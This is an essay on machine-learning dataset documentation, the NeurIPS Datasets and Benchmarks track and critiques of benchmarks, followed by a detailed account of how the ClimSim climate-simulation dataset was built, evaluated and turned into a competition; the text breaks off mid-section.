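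*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a field that often treated creating datasets as a mere "engineering exercise". People who expect little credit for a dataset have little reason to document it carefully, and many did not. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 papers that introduced image datasets. Of these papers, 36.6% included no information about the people who had labelled the images, and only 7.8% included the labellers' demographics.

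Poor documentation of a dataset can ruin the research that uses it. The BUPA Liver Disorders dataset, for instance, lists each person's results on five blood tests, the number of drinks they have a day, and a final column that its creators added to divide the rows into training and test sets. The task was to predict drinking from the blood tests. Because the documentation did not explain the columns clearly, researchers in many highly cited papers mistook the last column for the value to predict, and so trained their models to predict which set a row belonged to.

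### Datasheets and data statements

Two proposals from 2018 were meant to prevent such problems. Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a datasheet, an idea they borrowed from electronics, where manufacturers publish a sheet on each component's characteristics and recommended uses. The creators of a dataset write its datasheet by answering several dozen questions, which follow the life of the data:

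| Part of the datasheet | Typical questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset, and who paid for it? |
| Composition | What does each entry represent? Are there errors, gaps or confidential details? |
| Collection | How did you get the data? Did the people concerned know and consent? |
| Preprocessing | How did you clean and label the data, and did you keep the raw version? |
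| Uses | What have people used the data for, and what should nobody use them for? |
| Distribution | Who may have the data, and under what licence? |
| Maintenance | Who hosts the data and corrects errors? Will old versions stay available? |

A good answer under "composition" would have told users what the last column of the BUPA dataset was.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for text and speech datasets. In a data statement, the dataset's creators explain why they chose these texts or recordings, which variety of the language they contain, who the speakers and annotators are (age, gender, ethnicity, first language), and in what situation people spoke or wrote. Data statements are meant to let users predict where a system will fail. One for TIMIT, the speech dataset from 1988, would have warned developers how unrepresentative its speakers were.

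Datasheets and data statements share a weakness. Creators describe their own datasets in free text, and nobody requires or checks these descriptions unless a journal or conference does.

### The NeurIPS track and its first rules

The Datasets and Benchmarks track made this kind of documentation a condition of publication. NeurIPS (2021) required anyone submitting a new dataset to provide:

- documentation of the data and their intended uses, for which it recommended datasheets, data statements and similar frameworks
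- a link through which reviewers could view and download the data
- an explicit licence, ideally a Creative Commons one, and a statement accepting responsibility for any violation of rights
- a plan for hosting and maintenance that would keep the data available for a long time
- structured metadata on the dataset's web page, so that search engines could find it.

NeurIPS required that users be able to get the data without writing to the lead researcher. It allowed an exception for sensitive material such as medical records, if a large section of the public could apply for access and get a quick reply. Researchers submitting benchmarks had to supply whatever others needed to reproduce the results. Reviewing was single-blind, so reviewers knew who the authors were.

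In 2021, the first year of NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* track, 55% of accepted papers introduced datasets, 20% benchmarks and 25% both (Vanschoren and Yeung, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, 2021). These papers had their own proceedings. Since 2022, the track's papers have appeared in the main NeurIPS proceedings, according to the conference's page for the track. This change probably helped authors whose employers count publications in those proceedings.

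The table shows how the track grew. The 2023 figures come from *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), and the submission figures for 2024 and 2025 come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The number of acceptances in 2024 is calculated from the published acceptance rate.

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
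|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36% |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 33% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | about 460 | 25.3% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 497 | 25% |

The jump from about 15 papers a year to 174 was too sudden for a gradual rise in interest to explain. The track clearly changed what researchers could publish at NeurIPS, but it is harder to say whether it led them to build more datasets, because many of these papers would otherwise have gone to other conferences or to journals. The later growth also coincided with the boom in language models. Language processing accounted for about 15% of accepted papers in 2021 and about a third in 2025, although the organisers used different categories in the two years.

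### Croissant and the rules up to 2026

A free-text datasheet is hard for a busy reviewer to check and impossible for ordinary software to use. Licences were also a persistent problem. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* notes that NeurIPS began requiring authors to name a valid licence in 2022, tightening its policy, but practice elsewhere remained poor. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of over 1,800 text datasets in which 69% had an "unspecified" licence on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data. Someone who downloads such a dataset cannot tell whether they may train a commercial model on it.

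Croissant is a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets in a small text file that programs can read. For the Iris dataset, the description would begin with the name, web address and licence. It would then list the data file, with its location and format, and describe each record as one flower with five fields (four measurements and a species name). It would also state which column each field comes from. A program can use this description to load the data and check that the links work.

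NeurIPS encouraged authors to supply Croissant files in 2024, but many found them a burden to produce. By 2025, Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Dataverse could all generate the files automatically, and the Datasets & Benchmarks track made them compulsory (Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, 2025, *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*). Authors also had to put their data on one of these four platforms or show that their own hosting would last.

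Compliance was very high. *Croissant Baker* (2026), a paper on a tool for generating the files, reports that 426 of the 497 papers accepted in 2025 (85.7%) had a retrievable Croissant file. This figure understates compliance, because 69 of the 71 papers without a file gave no public address for a dataset, and some of these probably introduced no new data. Of the 425 papers that gave an address, 423 had a file.

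However, the platforms create the files, so this success does not show that authors took much care. The Responsible AI extension to Croissant is a better test because authors themselves use it to describe biases, sensitive content and how they collected the data. NeurIPS found in its review of the 2025 results that few submissions included it. In the organisers' survey, 58% of the 851 authors who replied thought the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and 11% of those 155 had judged the datasets from the papers alone. If the reviewers who replied were more conscientious than the rest, the share among all reviewers was higher.

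For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. It now requires the Responsible AI fields and, for datasets larger than 4 GB, a small sample that reviewers can inspect. It also requires code when the main contribution is something reviewers need to run, such as a benchmark suite. Review is double-blind by default. Researchers submitting a dataset can still ask for single-blind review if they cannot hide its origin, but under the NeurIPS guidelines for reviewers, papers whose main contribution is a benchmark must always be anonymous. Anonymity should reduce the advantage of well-known laboratories, although reviewers may still recognise a large project.

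The new name reflects a narrower view of which datasets are worth publishing. NeurIPS (2026) expects authors to state what claims their data can support, under what assumptions, and with what limits. A large collection of data with no defined problem is no longer enough. According to a separate NeurIPS (2026) FAQ for authors, ImageNet would belong in this track because its main contribution was a dataset, while the GraphCast weather model would belong in the main track.

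### What audits have found

Even if NeurIPS required documentation, authors could still do it badly. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined 60 datasets from the track's first three years, using a rubric of 18 elements in five groups, which covered the dataset's purpose, ethics, data collection and processing, data quality, and data management. For each element, reviewers decided whether the documentation met a minimum standard and, if it did, how far it met a higher one.

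The team developed the rubric on the first 30 datasets, then had two people apply it to each of another 30 chosen at random. The best-documented dataset passed 86% of the minimum criteria across the rubric's 18 elements, and the worst passed 39%. Authors most often neglected environmental footprint, ethical considerations and data management. The assessors agreed closely, with a median reliability of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they could discuss disagreements and revise their scores. People scoring independently would probably agree less.

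Some of these failures are more serious than others. A dataset may still be excellent for training a model even if its creators never estimated its electricity use, but without a maintenance plan it may disappear.

The track looks much better in comparison with scientific journals that specialise in describing data. In *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024), researchers compared papers from such journals with 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track:

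| Documented in the paper | Data journals | NeurIPS track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on generalising from the data | 8.14% | 65.08% |
| Social concerns | 12.35% | 58.36% |
| Speech context (language datasets only) | 17.21% | 72.22% |

Requirements and reviewing probably explain part of this difference. But the journals publish data from many sciences, and a dataset on soil chemistry may pose too little social risk to discuss. Machine-learning researchers were also discussing bias a good deal before the track opened. A comparison with machine-learning datasets from other conferences in the same years would better test the effect of the rules.

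Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, assessed the quality of benchmarks more generally by scoring 24 popular ones on 46 criteria. They drew the criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. A benchmark got 15 points for meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its developers mentioned the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. The team considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

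The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes working code and measures to keep test questions out of training data. For 17 of the 24, the developers had published no easy-to-run script for replicating their original results, and for another four the script reproduced only some of those results. For 14, the developers had neither run a model more than once nor reported statistical uncertainty. Because these are widely used benchmarks rather than a random sample, the typical benchmark could be better or worse.

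MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, had the lowest overall score, 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. A benchmark can evidently become influential without being well made. Once everyone reports a score, a developer who omits it may seem to be hiding something.

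These averages weight all criteria equally, so a contact address counts as much as a test of statistical significance. Reuel and colleagues concede that developers could raise their scores by meeting the easy criteria first. They also left out construct validity, which would take experts in each subject to judge.

### The criticism of general benchmarks

In the track's first year, Raji and colleagues published the best-known criticism of benchmarks on this point, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The paper criticised how researchers often treated high scores on ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as progress towards general visual or linguistic ability. Its title alludes to a children's book in which *Sesame Street*'s Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world.

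The argument is that a test of a general ability needs tasks that represent the whole range of that ability. Nobody has defined the range of "language understanding", so designers cannot draw a representative sample from it. They instead choose tasks for which data are available or which colleagues already use. Most GLUE tasks, for example, involve matching one piece of text with another. A good score on GLUE shows that a model can do those tasks, and any broader conclusion needs separate evidence.

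This is a convincing objection to calling a benchmark a measure of general ability, but it is less damaging to using benchmarks to choose between methods. The ImageNot experiment suggests that a test can identify the better method even when no one is sure what the test measures. That defence is weaker for DecodingTrust, whose title describes it as a "comprehensive assessment" of trustworthiness. A company deciding whether a model is safe to use with patients or bank customers needs to know what the model's score means, which a ranking does not show.

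Reviews from 2025 and 2026 show how widespread these worries have become. Eriksson and colleagues collected about 110 publications mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, almost 55% of them from 2023 or later. They found nine groups of problems, including poor documentation, weak construct validity and incentives to game the results. They started from the paper by Raji and colleagues and followed citations in both directions, which helps explain why many of the works share its concerns. Their review is a good guide to what critics say, but it cannot show how common each flaw is. The review by Bean and colleagues provides a better estimate for construct validity. The 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues is about a different weakness, saturation.

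Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capabilities. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as an improvement in safety, which critics call "safetywashing". The correlation gives some support to the view that different benchmarks reflect a common underlying ability, but it also makes these benchmarks less useful as a separate measure of safety.

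Some benchmark designers have responded by adding tasks. BIG-bench, a collaborative language benchmark from 2022, has more than 200. Adding tasks makes a test harder to beat with one trick, but tasks chosen for convenience are still not a representative sample, however many there are. Other designers have tried to protect their tests from contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. They encrypt the questions or add a unique string of characters so that developers can find and remove copies. Reuel and colleagues found that only a few of their 24 benchmarks had such protection, and the protection depends on developers' cooperation.

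Designers can also keep part of a test secret or replace the questions regularly. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes. NeurIPS permits a private test set only alongside a public dataset that is the paper's main contribution. Regular replacement keeps the questions new, but scores from different versions of the test may not be comparable.

The 2026 rules of the NeurIPS track contain the most direct response to Raji and colleagues. In the Responsible AI metadata, authors must state what real-world concept their data represent, provide evidence that the data capture it, and list the uses for which they have and have not established validity. NeurIPS can reject papers that omit this. An automated report shows reviewers whether the metadata field is present, but they must judge the evidence themselves, often outside their own subject. *Datasheets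 Aren't Enough* (2025) had criticised the track's earlier policies for mainly requiring descriptions of data. The 2026 rules go further by requiring evidence, provided that reviewers enforce them.

### What repositories can do after release

A conference has the most control over a dataset before publication. NeurIPS can remove a paper if its authors change the data in a way that invalidates the reviews or fail to make the data public on time. After publication, it relies largely on the authors' promises. The sites that store datasets are better placed to help, and Longjohn and colleagues describe what these sites can do.

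Repositories can assign a dataset a new version number whenever a file changes and record what changed and why. This can prevent the confusion that arose with the Iris dataset, which has only 150 flowers but circulated for years in several versions. In one, the 90th flower had a petal length of 5 cm instead of 4 cm, and in another, the 35th and 38th flowers had wrong measurements. Published accuracies on Iris are therefore not always comparable.

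Corrections are harder to spread. A German credit dataset from 1994 is used to classify bank customers as good or bad risks, but its documentation mislabels eight variables. For example, it lists the housing code for renters as the code for owners. The statistician Ulrike Grömping tracked down the original sources and donated a corrected version in 2019, but it had a new name, and the faulty version had already been in wide use for 25 years. A prominent warning on the old page would probably reach more users than a separate, corrected dataset.

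Dataset creators sometimes withdraw their work. Tiny Images' creators withdrew the collection of 80 million small pictures because it contained offensive content, and the website Papers with Code put a notice on the dataset's page telling researchers not to use it. Withdrawals are rarely this clear. In a study of six prominent cases, three of the datasets had disappeared without any stated reason. Researchers often continue to publish results on withdrawn data because they have old copies or never heard about the withdrawal. Longjohn and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent page for each dataset that explains why it was withdrawn and what people who still have it should do.

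Repositories can also record use. If a dataset has its own permanent identifier, such as a DOI, authors can cite the data directly and others can trace those citations. Many repositories count downloads. OpenML also counts the experiments on its platform that use each dataset, which is stronger evidence of use than downloads. No repository records all use, though, since a laboratory may download a file once and train a hundred models on it.

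Some popular repositories, including Zenodo, store data without reviewing it. General repositories also hold data from so many subjects that their staff could not judge most of it. A dataset therefore needs both peer review at a conference and maintenance by a repository.

### The prizes and their reasons

In 2023 the track gave its dataset award to ClimSim and its benchmark award to DecodingTrust. The judges' reasons are not public. The announcement by Globerson and colleagues and the press release from NeurIPS (2023) both describe the winning papers by reprinting their abstracts.

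PRISM won the track's only best paper award in 2024, and this time the conference explained the choice on its website. Cuturi and colleagues described training on human feedback as an important area in which people's differing preferences, values and beliefs cause difficulties. They praised PRISM for its diverse participants, its range of subjective and multicultural views, and its comparison of more than 20 models. They also said that it had "high societal value" and would enable research on pluralism and disagreement. These are good reasons to expect PRISM to be useful, but none of them refers to work that other researchers had already done with it.

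The awards show that experts thought highly of the three resources, which they chose from 322 accepted papers in 2023 and about 460 in 2024. Six of the eight judges in 2023 had founded the track or served on its first advisory committee. The judges were well qualified to recognise careful dataset work, but they may also have shared a particular idea of what it should look like.

Even experts find it hard to choose the best dataset paper. The track's chairs wrote in 2025 that reviewers' scores for such papers tend to be high and close together, partly because a dataset is seldom technically wrong in the way a proof or an algorithm can be. A dataset that fills a gap in a small field may also be as valuable as one on a fashionable topic. In both 2024 and 2025, the chairs therefore had senior reviewers rank the papers as well as score them. In its review of the 2025 track, the conference acknowledged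 that it still needs a shared way to assess impact, and suggested that authors might have to include a section on "demonstrated impact".

A prize can also create some of the influence that people later take as proof that the judges chose well. Winners receive publicity, and researchers looking for a dataset may prefer one with an award. One could separate this effect from quality by comparing the later use of winning papers with that of papers the judges ranked almost as high, but doing this properly would require NeurIPS to release its confidential rankings.

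NeurIPS's separate Test of Time Award, given to a paper from ten years earlier, is much better evidence of influence. The 2023 winner, a 2013 paper on word2vec (a method of representing words as lists of numbers), had over 40,000 citations by then. ClimSim and DecodingTrust will be old enough to win in 2033, and PRISM in 2034.

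## How ClimSim was built and released in 2023

ClimSim, the winner of the 2023 dataset award, is a record of a climate simulation that takes a lot of computation to run. The simulation's most demanding part calculates what clouds and storms do, and the data is arranged so that people can train a substitute for it that needs less computation.

### Why climate models need parameterisations

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns and each column into levels. It stores the average temperature, humidity and wind for each resulting box and uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate the values a few minutes later. According to *ClimSim* (Yu, Hannah and colleagues, 2023), the smallest feature a typical model can represent is 80–200 km across, about the size of a US county. Representing clouds accurately requires a grid spacing of 100 m or less. Going from 100 km to 100 m multiplies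 the number of columns by a million, and the finer grid also needs shorter time steps.

Clouds affect the averages, so a model cannot ignore them. Vapour heats the air when it condenses, storms carry moisture upwards, and cloud tops reflect sunlight. Climate models therefore use parameterisations to estimate the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from the box's averages. The German climate model ICON, for example, normally represents all the convective clouds in a column by one updraft and one downdraft (Heuer, Beucler and colleagues, *Beyond the Training Data*, 2025), although a real column of that size can contain dozens of storms at different stages.

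Such simplifications cause errors that can grow over a long simulation. Current models project that extreme rain will become more frequent as the climate warms, but their estimates of the increase vary widely. *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (2018) attributes part of this variation in the tropics to differences in the models' cloud schemes. It also describes the idea behind ClimSim, which is to fit a statistical model to the output of a simulation that represents clouds better but takes too much computing power to run routinely.

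### A small cloud simulation in every column

The multi-scale model is one such computationally intensive simulation. It has an ordinary coarse grid but runs a small, detailed cloud simulation inside every column instead of using a cloud parameterisation. The E3SM project, which develops the US Department of Energy's climate model, describes this method as a middle ground between parameterisations that need little computation and detailed cloud simulations of the whole globe.

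ClimSim comes from the project's multi-scale model, E3SM-MMF. Each nested simulation in it is a vertical slice of the atmosphere, made up of 64 narrow columns 2 km apart. The slice is 128 km long and has no width, because a three-dimensional version would have cost far more. Its time step is 10 seconds, while that of the surrounding "host" model is 20 minutes. Zheng, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling*, break down how each pair of input and output arises:

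1. The host model calculates the average state of a column. This is the input.
2. These averages update the nested simulation, which still contains the clouds from the previous step.
3. The nested simulation runs for 20 minutes of simulated time.
4. The model averages the result over the 64 narrow columns. The change in the averages is the main part of the output.
5. The host model adds other processes, such as wind carrying air between columns, and the cycle starts again.

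The nested simulations do not exchange data directly, so each one is a self-contained calculation with a known list of input and output variables. A trained network with the same inputs and outputs could in principle replace it without changes to the rest of the climate model. There is a strong incentive to do this because multi-scale simulations often require 100 times as much computing as conventional ones, according to OLCF's *ECP advances the science of atmospheric convection modeling* (2022), an article from a US supercomputing centre.

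Researchers can also get training data by simulating the whole globe on a fine grid and averaging the results onto a coarse one. They must then choose how to average and which differences to count as small-scale effects. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment on a simplified ocean model that tested three ways of averaging and five definitions of the small-scale effect. The trained networks' performance was very sensitive to both choices. Storage is another obstacle. Heuer and colleagues point out that two well-known collections of fine-grid simulations provide three-dimensional data only every three hours, too infrequently for learning what happens in 20 minutes.

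The multi-scale model removes the need for these choices by imposing a boundary between large and small scales. The real atmosphere has no such boundary, and Heuer and colleagues, who have trained networks on ClimSim, call the separation useful but artificial.

### Ten simulated years

The team ran E3SM-MMF on Perlmutter, a Department of Energy supercomputer, and used about 9,800 hours of graphics-processor time. Most of that went on the high-resolution simulation, which occupied 128 processors for about three days. Its grid has 21,600 columns, roughly 1.5 degrees apart, and the team saved the state of every column before and after each cloud calculation. The number of samples is therefore

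21,600 columns × 72 steps a day × 3,650 days = 5,676,480,000,

or about 5.7 billion. This count treats every column at every step as a separate sample. Neighbouring columns often have similar weather, and a column changes little in 20 minutes, so the data contain much less independent information than the total suggests.

The team also released two smaller versions for people who want to try out ideas quickly.

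| Version | Columns | Samples | Size | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High resolution | 21,600 | 5.7 billion | 41.2 TB | real continents and oceans |
| Low resolution | 384 | 101 million | 744 GB | real continents and oceans |
| Low-resolution aquaplanet | 384 | 101 million | 744 GB | ocean everywhere, no seasons |

The aquaplanet is the easiest version, because a network does not have to learn how storms over land differ from storms at sea. Most earlier datasets of this kind were aquaplanets. As far as Yu and colleagues knew, the earlier datasets with real continents lacked some of the variables a climate model needs to connect the atmosphere to the land.

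### What a network has to predict

In the standard version of the task, a network takes 124 numbers about a column of atmosphere and predicts 128. Most of these numbers belong to vertical profiles, which have one value for each of the 60 levels from the ground to a height of about 65 km.

| Input | Numbers | Output | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 60 | Rate of heating | 60 |
| Humidity | 60 | Rate of moistening | 60 |
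| Surface pressure | 1 | Rain and snow | 2 |
| Incoming sunlight | 1 | Sunlight and heat radiation at the surface | 6 |
| Heat and evaporation from the surface | 2 | | |

The heating rate, or heating tendency, is

(T after − T before) / 1,200 s,

where the two temperatures are those before and after the cloud and radiation calculations, and 1,200 seconds is the host model's 20-minute step. If the air at one level warms from 280.00 to 280.06 kelvin, the tendency is 0.06 / 1,200 = 0.00005 kelvin per second, or 4.3 degrees a day. Earlier studies had reported errors in tendencies, so using them made comparison easier.

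To compare errors in heating, moisture and rain, the team converted them to watts per square metre. For heating, the conversion multiplies the heating rate by the heat capacity of air and by the layer's mass of air per square metre. In a layer that accounts for 2,000 pascals of pressure (about 2% of the atmosphere), a heating rate of 0.00005 kelvin per second comes to roughly 10 watts per square metre. Without the mass factor, an error in the very thin air at 60 km would count as much as the same error near the ground.

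An expanded version of the task has 617 inputs and 368 outputs. The additional inputs include wind, cloud water, cloud ice, ozone and surface reflectivity. The additional outputs are changes in wind, cloud water and cloud ice, which a network must also predict to replace the nested simulation completely.

### Splitting the data by time

Yu and colleagues split the ten years chronologically and kept the last two for testing. If they had assigned samples at random, a column's state at noon might have gone into the training data and its nearly identical state at 12:20 into the test data, and a network could have scored well by memorising. They also left out the month between the two periods so that no weather system could carry over from the training data into the test data.

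The ClimSim team trained its own baselines on seven years of data and validated them on the eighth, with no gap in between. In the later *ClimSim-Online*, Yu and colleagues advised users to also leave at least a month between the training and validation data. The missing gap could have slightly inflated the validation scores, but it did not affect the test scores.

The split tests networks on new weather but not on a new climate, because sea temperatures followed the same average seasonal cycle, based on 2005–2014, in all ten years. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026), a study of how such networks perform in a changing climate, therefore calls ClimSim's simulation "stationary".

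According to the 2023 datasheet, the team planned to withhold the test years until independent groups had developed enough models.

### The six baselines

The team trained six kinds of neural network on the low-resolution version with real continents. They kept every seventh time step, which left about 10 million training samples, less than 0.2% of the number in the full high-resolution dataset.

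Three of the networks give a single prediction. The multilayer perceptron is the simplest and connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. The convolutional network detects the same small patterns at every height. The encoder-decoder compresses the 124 inputs into five numbers and computes all the outputs from them, which makes it easier to study what the network has learned.

The other three can represent uncertainty. Heteroskedastic regression predicts an average and a spread for each output. The randomised prior network is a group of 128 perceptrons, and differences between their predictions indicate how uncertain the result is. The conditional variational autoencoder uses random numbers to generate a range of possible outcomes.

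The two main metrics were the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the mistakes, and the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. An R² of 1 is perfect. A network that always predicted the average would score 0, and a worse one would have a negative score. The table gives the results for three of the ten kinds of output, with errors in watts per square metre.

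| Network | Heating MAE | Heating R² | Surface sunlight MAE | Surface sunlight R² | Rain MAE | Rain R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 2.68 | 0.589 | 13.36 | 0.983 | 34.33 | −38.69 |
| Convolutional network | 2.59 | 0.627 | 18.85 | 0.944 | 37.83 | 0.077 |
| Encoder-decoder | 2.86 | 0.542 | 14.97 | 0.980 | 37.25 | −17.91 |
| Heteroskedastic regression | 2.85 | 0.568 | 19.82 | 0.959 | 42.38 | −68.35 |
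| Randomised prior network | 2.69 | 0.617 | 18.88 | 0.968 | 37.46 | −67.94 |
| Variational autoencoder | 2.73 | 0.590 | 19.73 | 0.957 | 38.81 | −0.93 |

### Why rain was hardest

All six networks predicted surface sunlight well and rain badly. A rainfall error of 34 watts per square metre corresponds to about 1.2 mm a day, and the global average rainfall is a little under 3 mm a day.

The huge negative R² values, however, probably exaggerate the problem. The team calculated R² separately at each location and then averaged the results. Where it hardly ever rains, the true values barely vary, and because R² divides the error by that variation, small mistakes produce an enormous negative score. If 383 of the 384 columns scored 0.7 and one desert column scored −15,000, the average would be about −38, close to the perceptron's result. The paper's supplement includes another set of scores for the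 same perceptron design, with almost the same mean absolute error for rain (33.89) but an R² of −1.49. A few dry places could easily explain the difference.

Rain is also hard to predict for physical reasons. Averaging over a column removes all information about how its clouds are arranged, and according to *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024), this adds uncertainty that no parameterisation can remove using the averages alone. For example, two columns can have the same average temperature and humidity at every level even though one contains a mature thunderstorm and the other scattered small clouds. The first will produce much more rain in the next 20 minutes, but a network receives identical inputs for both and can at best predict an amount in between. The nested simulation avoids this problem because it keeps its clouds from one step to the next, but ClimSim does not include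 that small-scale state.

The team also reported the continuous ranked probability score for networks that express uncertainty. This score rewards a forecast for giving a realistic range, which gives these networks an advantage, and it equals the mean absolute error when the forecast is a single number. The randomised prior network scored 30.08 for rain, better than the perceptron's 34.33, although its mean absolute error was worse.

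Adding inputs improved the predictions even more. A perceptron trained on the expanded version of the task cut the mean absolute error for rain from 33.89 to 23.74 and raised R² from −1.49 to 0.83. So the original task was hard partly because the team chose a small set of inputs, which left out the water already in the clouds.

Yu and colleagues write that the expanded variables improved accuracy uniformly at both resolutions, but in their high-resolution results the mean absolute error for heating rose slightly, from 2.80 to 2.89. The error for rain fell by 30%, yet the R² for rain was −0.115 with and without the expanded variables, which is odd for two networks with such different errors. They also considered the high-resolution networks adequate because their R² values were similar to the low-resolution ones. The values were similar for surface radiation, but the expanded network's R²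 for rain was 0.83 at low resolution and −0.115 at high resolution.

### Why no network won everywhere

The perceptron had the lowest mean absolute error on all eight surface outputs, and the convolutional network had the lowest on heating and moistening. On R² for heating and moistening, the perceptron did better in the lower atmosphere, and four of the other networks did better in the upper atmosphere.

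The convolutional network's design may partly explain this. It processes a column as a sequence of levels, which suits profiles, but single values such as surface pressure have to be repeated at all 60 levels to fit its format. The perceptron's design does not account for height, so it processes every number the same way.

Unequal tuning is another likely reason. The team tried 8,257 configurations of the perceptron, retrained the best 160 on more data and chose the best of those. They ran 300 trials for heteroskedastic regression. Most of the encoder-decoder's settings came from an earlier study of a different climate model, and the randomised prior network used the perceptron's layer sizes. The networks also trained for different lengths of time and with different loss functions. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that this makes it hard to separate the effects of architecture from those of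 tuning, and promised more uniform baselines in future releases.

The results therefore do not show that a plain perceptron is the best design for predicting surface conditions. They were more useful as baselines for others to beat. A newcomer could try to do so without much equipment, since the perceptron has only about 1.75 million parameters.

### Opening the problem to outsiders

Before ClimSim, a machine-learning researcher who wanted to work on this problem usually needed a climate scientist to run the simulation and choose the variables. The choice matters because the network must supply the land model with certain outputs, such as the sunlight reaching the ground. ClimSim removed the need to make this choice by providing the complete set of variables.

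The raw data would still have been hard for many people to use, because each version consists of 525,600 files in NetCDF, a format common in climate science, with separate files for the inputs and outputs of each time step. The team published scripts that thin out the time steps, combine the columns into one long list of samples, and rescale each variable at each level. Humidity near the ground is thousands of times higher than in the upper atmosphere, so without rescaling a network would mostly learn about the lowest levels. The team also supplied code for training and scoring the baselines, and charts of each variable's distribution.

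The ClimSim team included developers of the climate model, other climate scientists and machine-learning researchers. Bell (2023), in *Machine learning climate simulation dataset paper wins award at prominent AI conference*, quotes the lead author, Sungduk Yu, as saying that 56 scientists from 20 institutions took part. Yu and colleagues suggest that having so many interested people agree on the data made the computing less likely to be wasted. That is plausible, since many of the likely first users had helped design the dataset, but for the same reason, early use by these groups would be weak evidence of its appeal to outsiders. When the team wrote the datasheet, nobody had yet used ClimSim for any task.

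The figure of 5.7 billion samples attracted attention, but a carefully chosen fraction of the data was enough for two later projects, which suggests that the smaller version was a good idea. *Paraformer* (2024), which tests a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) on the problem, uses the 744 GB version with real continents. It thins the data further because memory was limited, and keeps the original variables so that its results can be compared with the published baselines. Heuer and colleagues used the high-resolution version, but took only the first two days of each month and, after more thinning, trained on about 25 million samples.

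### What the data leave out

ClimSim uses the output of one simulator, E3SM-MMF, as the truth. A network with a perfect score would therefore reproduce the simulator's mistakes too. Yu and colleagues list several simplifications that could cause such mistakes. The nested simulations are two-dimensional slices with 2 km spacing, which is too coarse for small clouds. Simulating clouds accurately requires 100 m spacing. Air that leaves one end of a slice re-enters at the other, so a storm cannot move into the next column. The slices also leave out hills and differences in land surface within a column. The simulator cannot represent how airborne particles change the number of droplets in a cloud, and its ocean does not respond to the atmosphere.

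Heuer and colleagues found that the high-resolution version has too much rain on average compared with observations, especially in the tropical rain belt and at middle to high latitudes. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025), a later paper by members of the ClimSim team and others, mentions studies that found biases or unphysical patterns specific to E3SM-MMF. It leaves out comparisons with observations, explaining that its aim was to reproduce the simulator.

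Using the data in another climate model can also take extra work. ClimSim's heating tendencies combine the effects of clouds and radiation, but ICON calculates radiation separately. Heuer and colleagues had to estimate the radiation part and subtract it so that ICON wouldn't count it twice. Their estimate was only approximate because the small-scale cloud state was missing.

ClimSim lacks some of the variables users need to check that water and energy are conserved. The water entering a column should equal the water leaving it plus any change in storage, but the dataset omits rain and snow that are still falling at the end of a time step. Yu and colleagues estimate that this causes errors of a couple of percent in the water budget. Users cannot balance the energy budget either, because the outputs do not include the radiation that escapes to space. The team planned to add the missing variables,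 along with simulations of warmer climates.

The first release, in 2023, had no simple tool for running a trained network inside the climate model, so users could measure only a network's offline skill, not its online performance. The team called the dataset a "first step" and said they would build such a tool later.

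## What the ClimSim competition achieved, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 members of the ClimSim team turned their dataset into a public contest with $50,000 in prizes, and about 700 teams entered. The contest scored only offline skill, but climate scientists need networks that perform well online, when run inside the climate model. Some of the organisers then built networks based on the winning entries and ran them online. Few benchmarks get a follow-up like this, so ClimSim is an unusually good case for studying whether opening a scientific problem to outsiders helps to solve it.

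### Why an accurate network can ruin a simulation

In an offline test, the network predicts one step at a time, always starting from a correct state of the atmosphere. In a hybrid simulation, the network replaces part of the climate model, and each prediction changes the atmosphere it receives as its next input. This happens every 20 minutes of simulated time, or 26,280 times a year.

Small errors are especially harmful when they always have the same sign. Suppose the temperature change at some level has a standard deviation of 0.06 kelvin per step, and a network's predictions are 0.006 kelvin too warm on average. Offline, this bias lowers the R² for that level by only (0.006 / 0.06)² = 0.01. Online, over the 26,280 steps in a year, it would add up to 0.006 × 26,280 ≈ 158 kelvin if nothing opposed it. In reality, warmer air radiates more heat and winds carry some of it away, so the drift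 would be far smaller, but it could still spoil a climate simulation. Independent random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, adding up to about 1 kelvin over the year.

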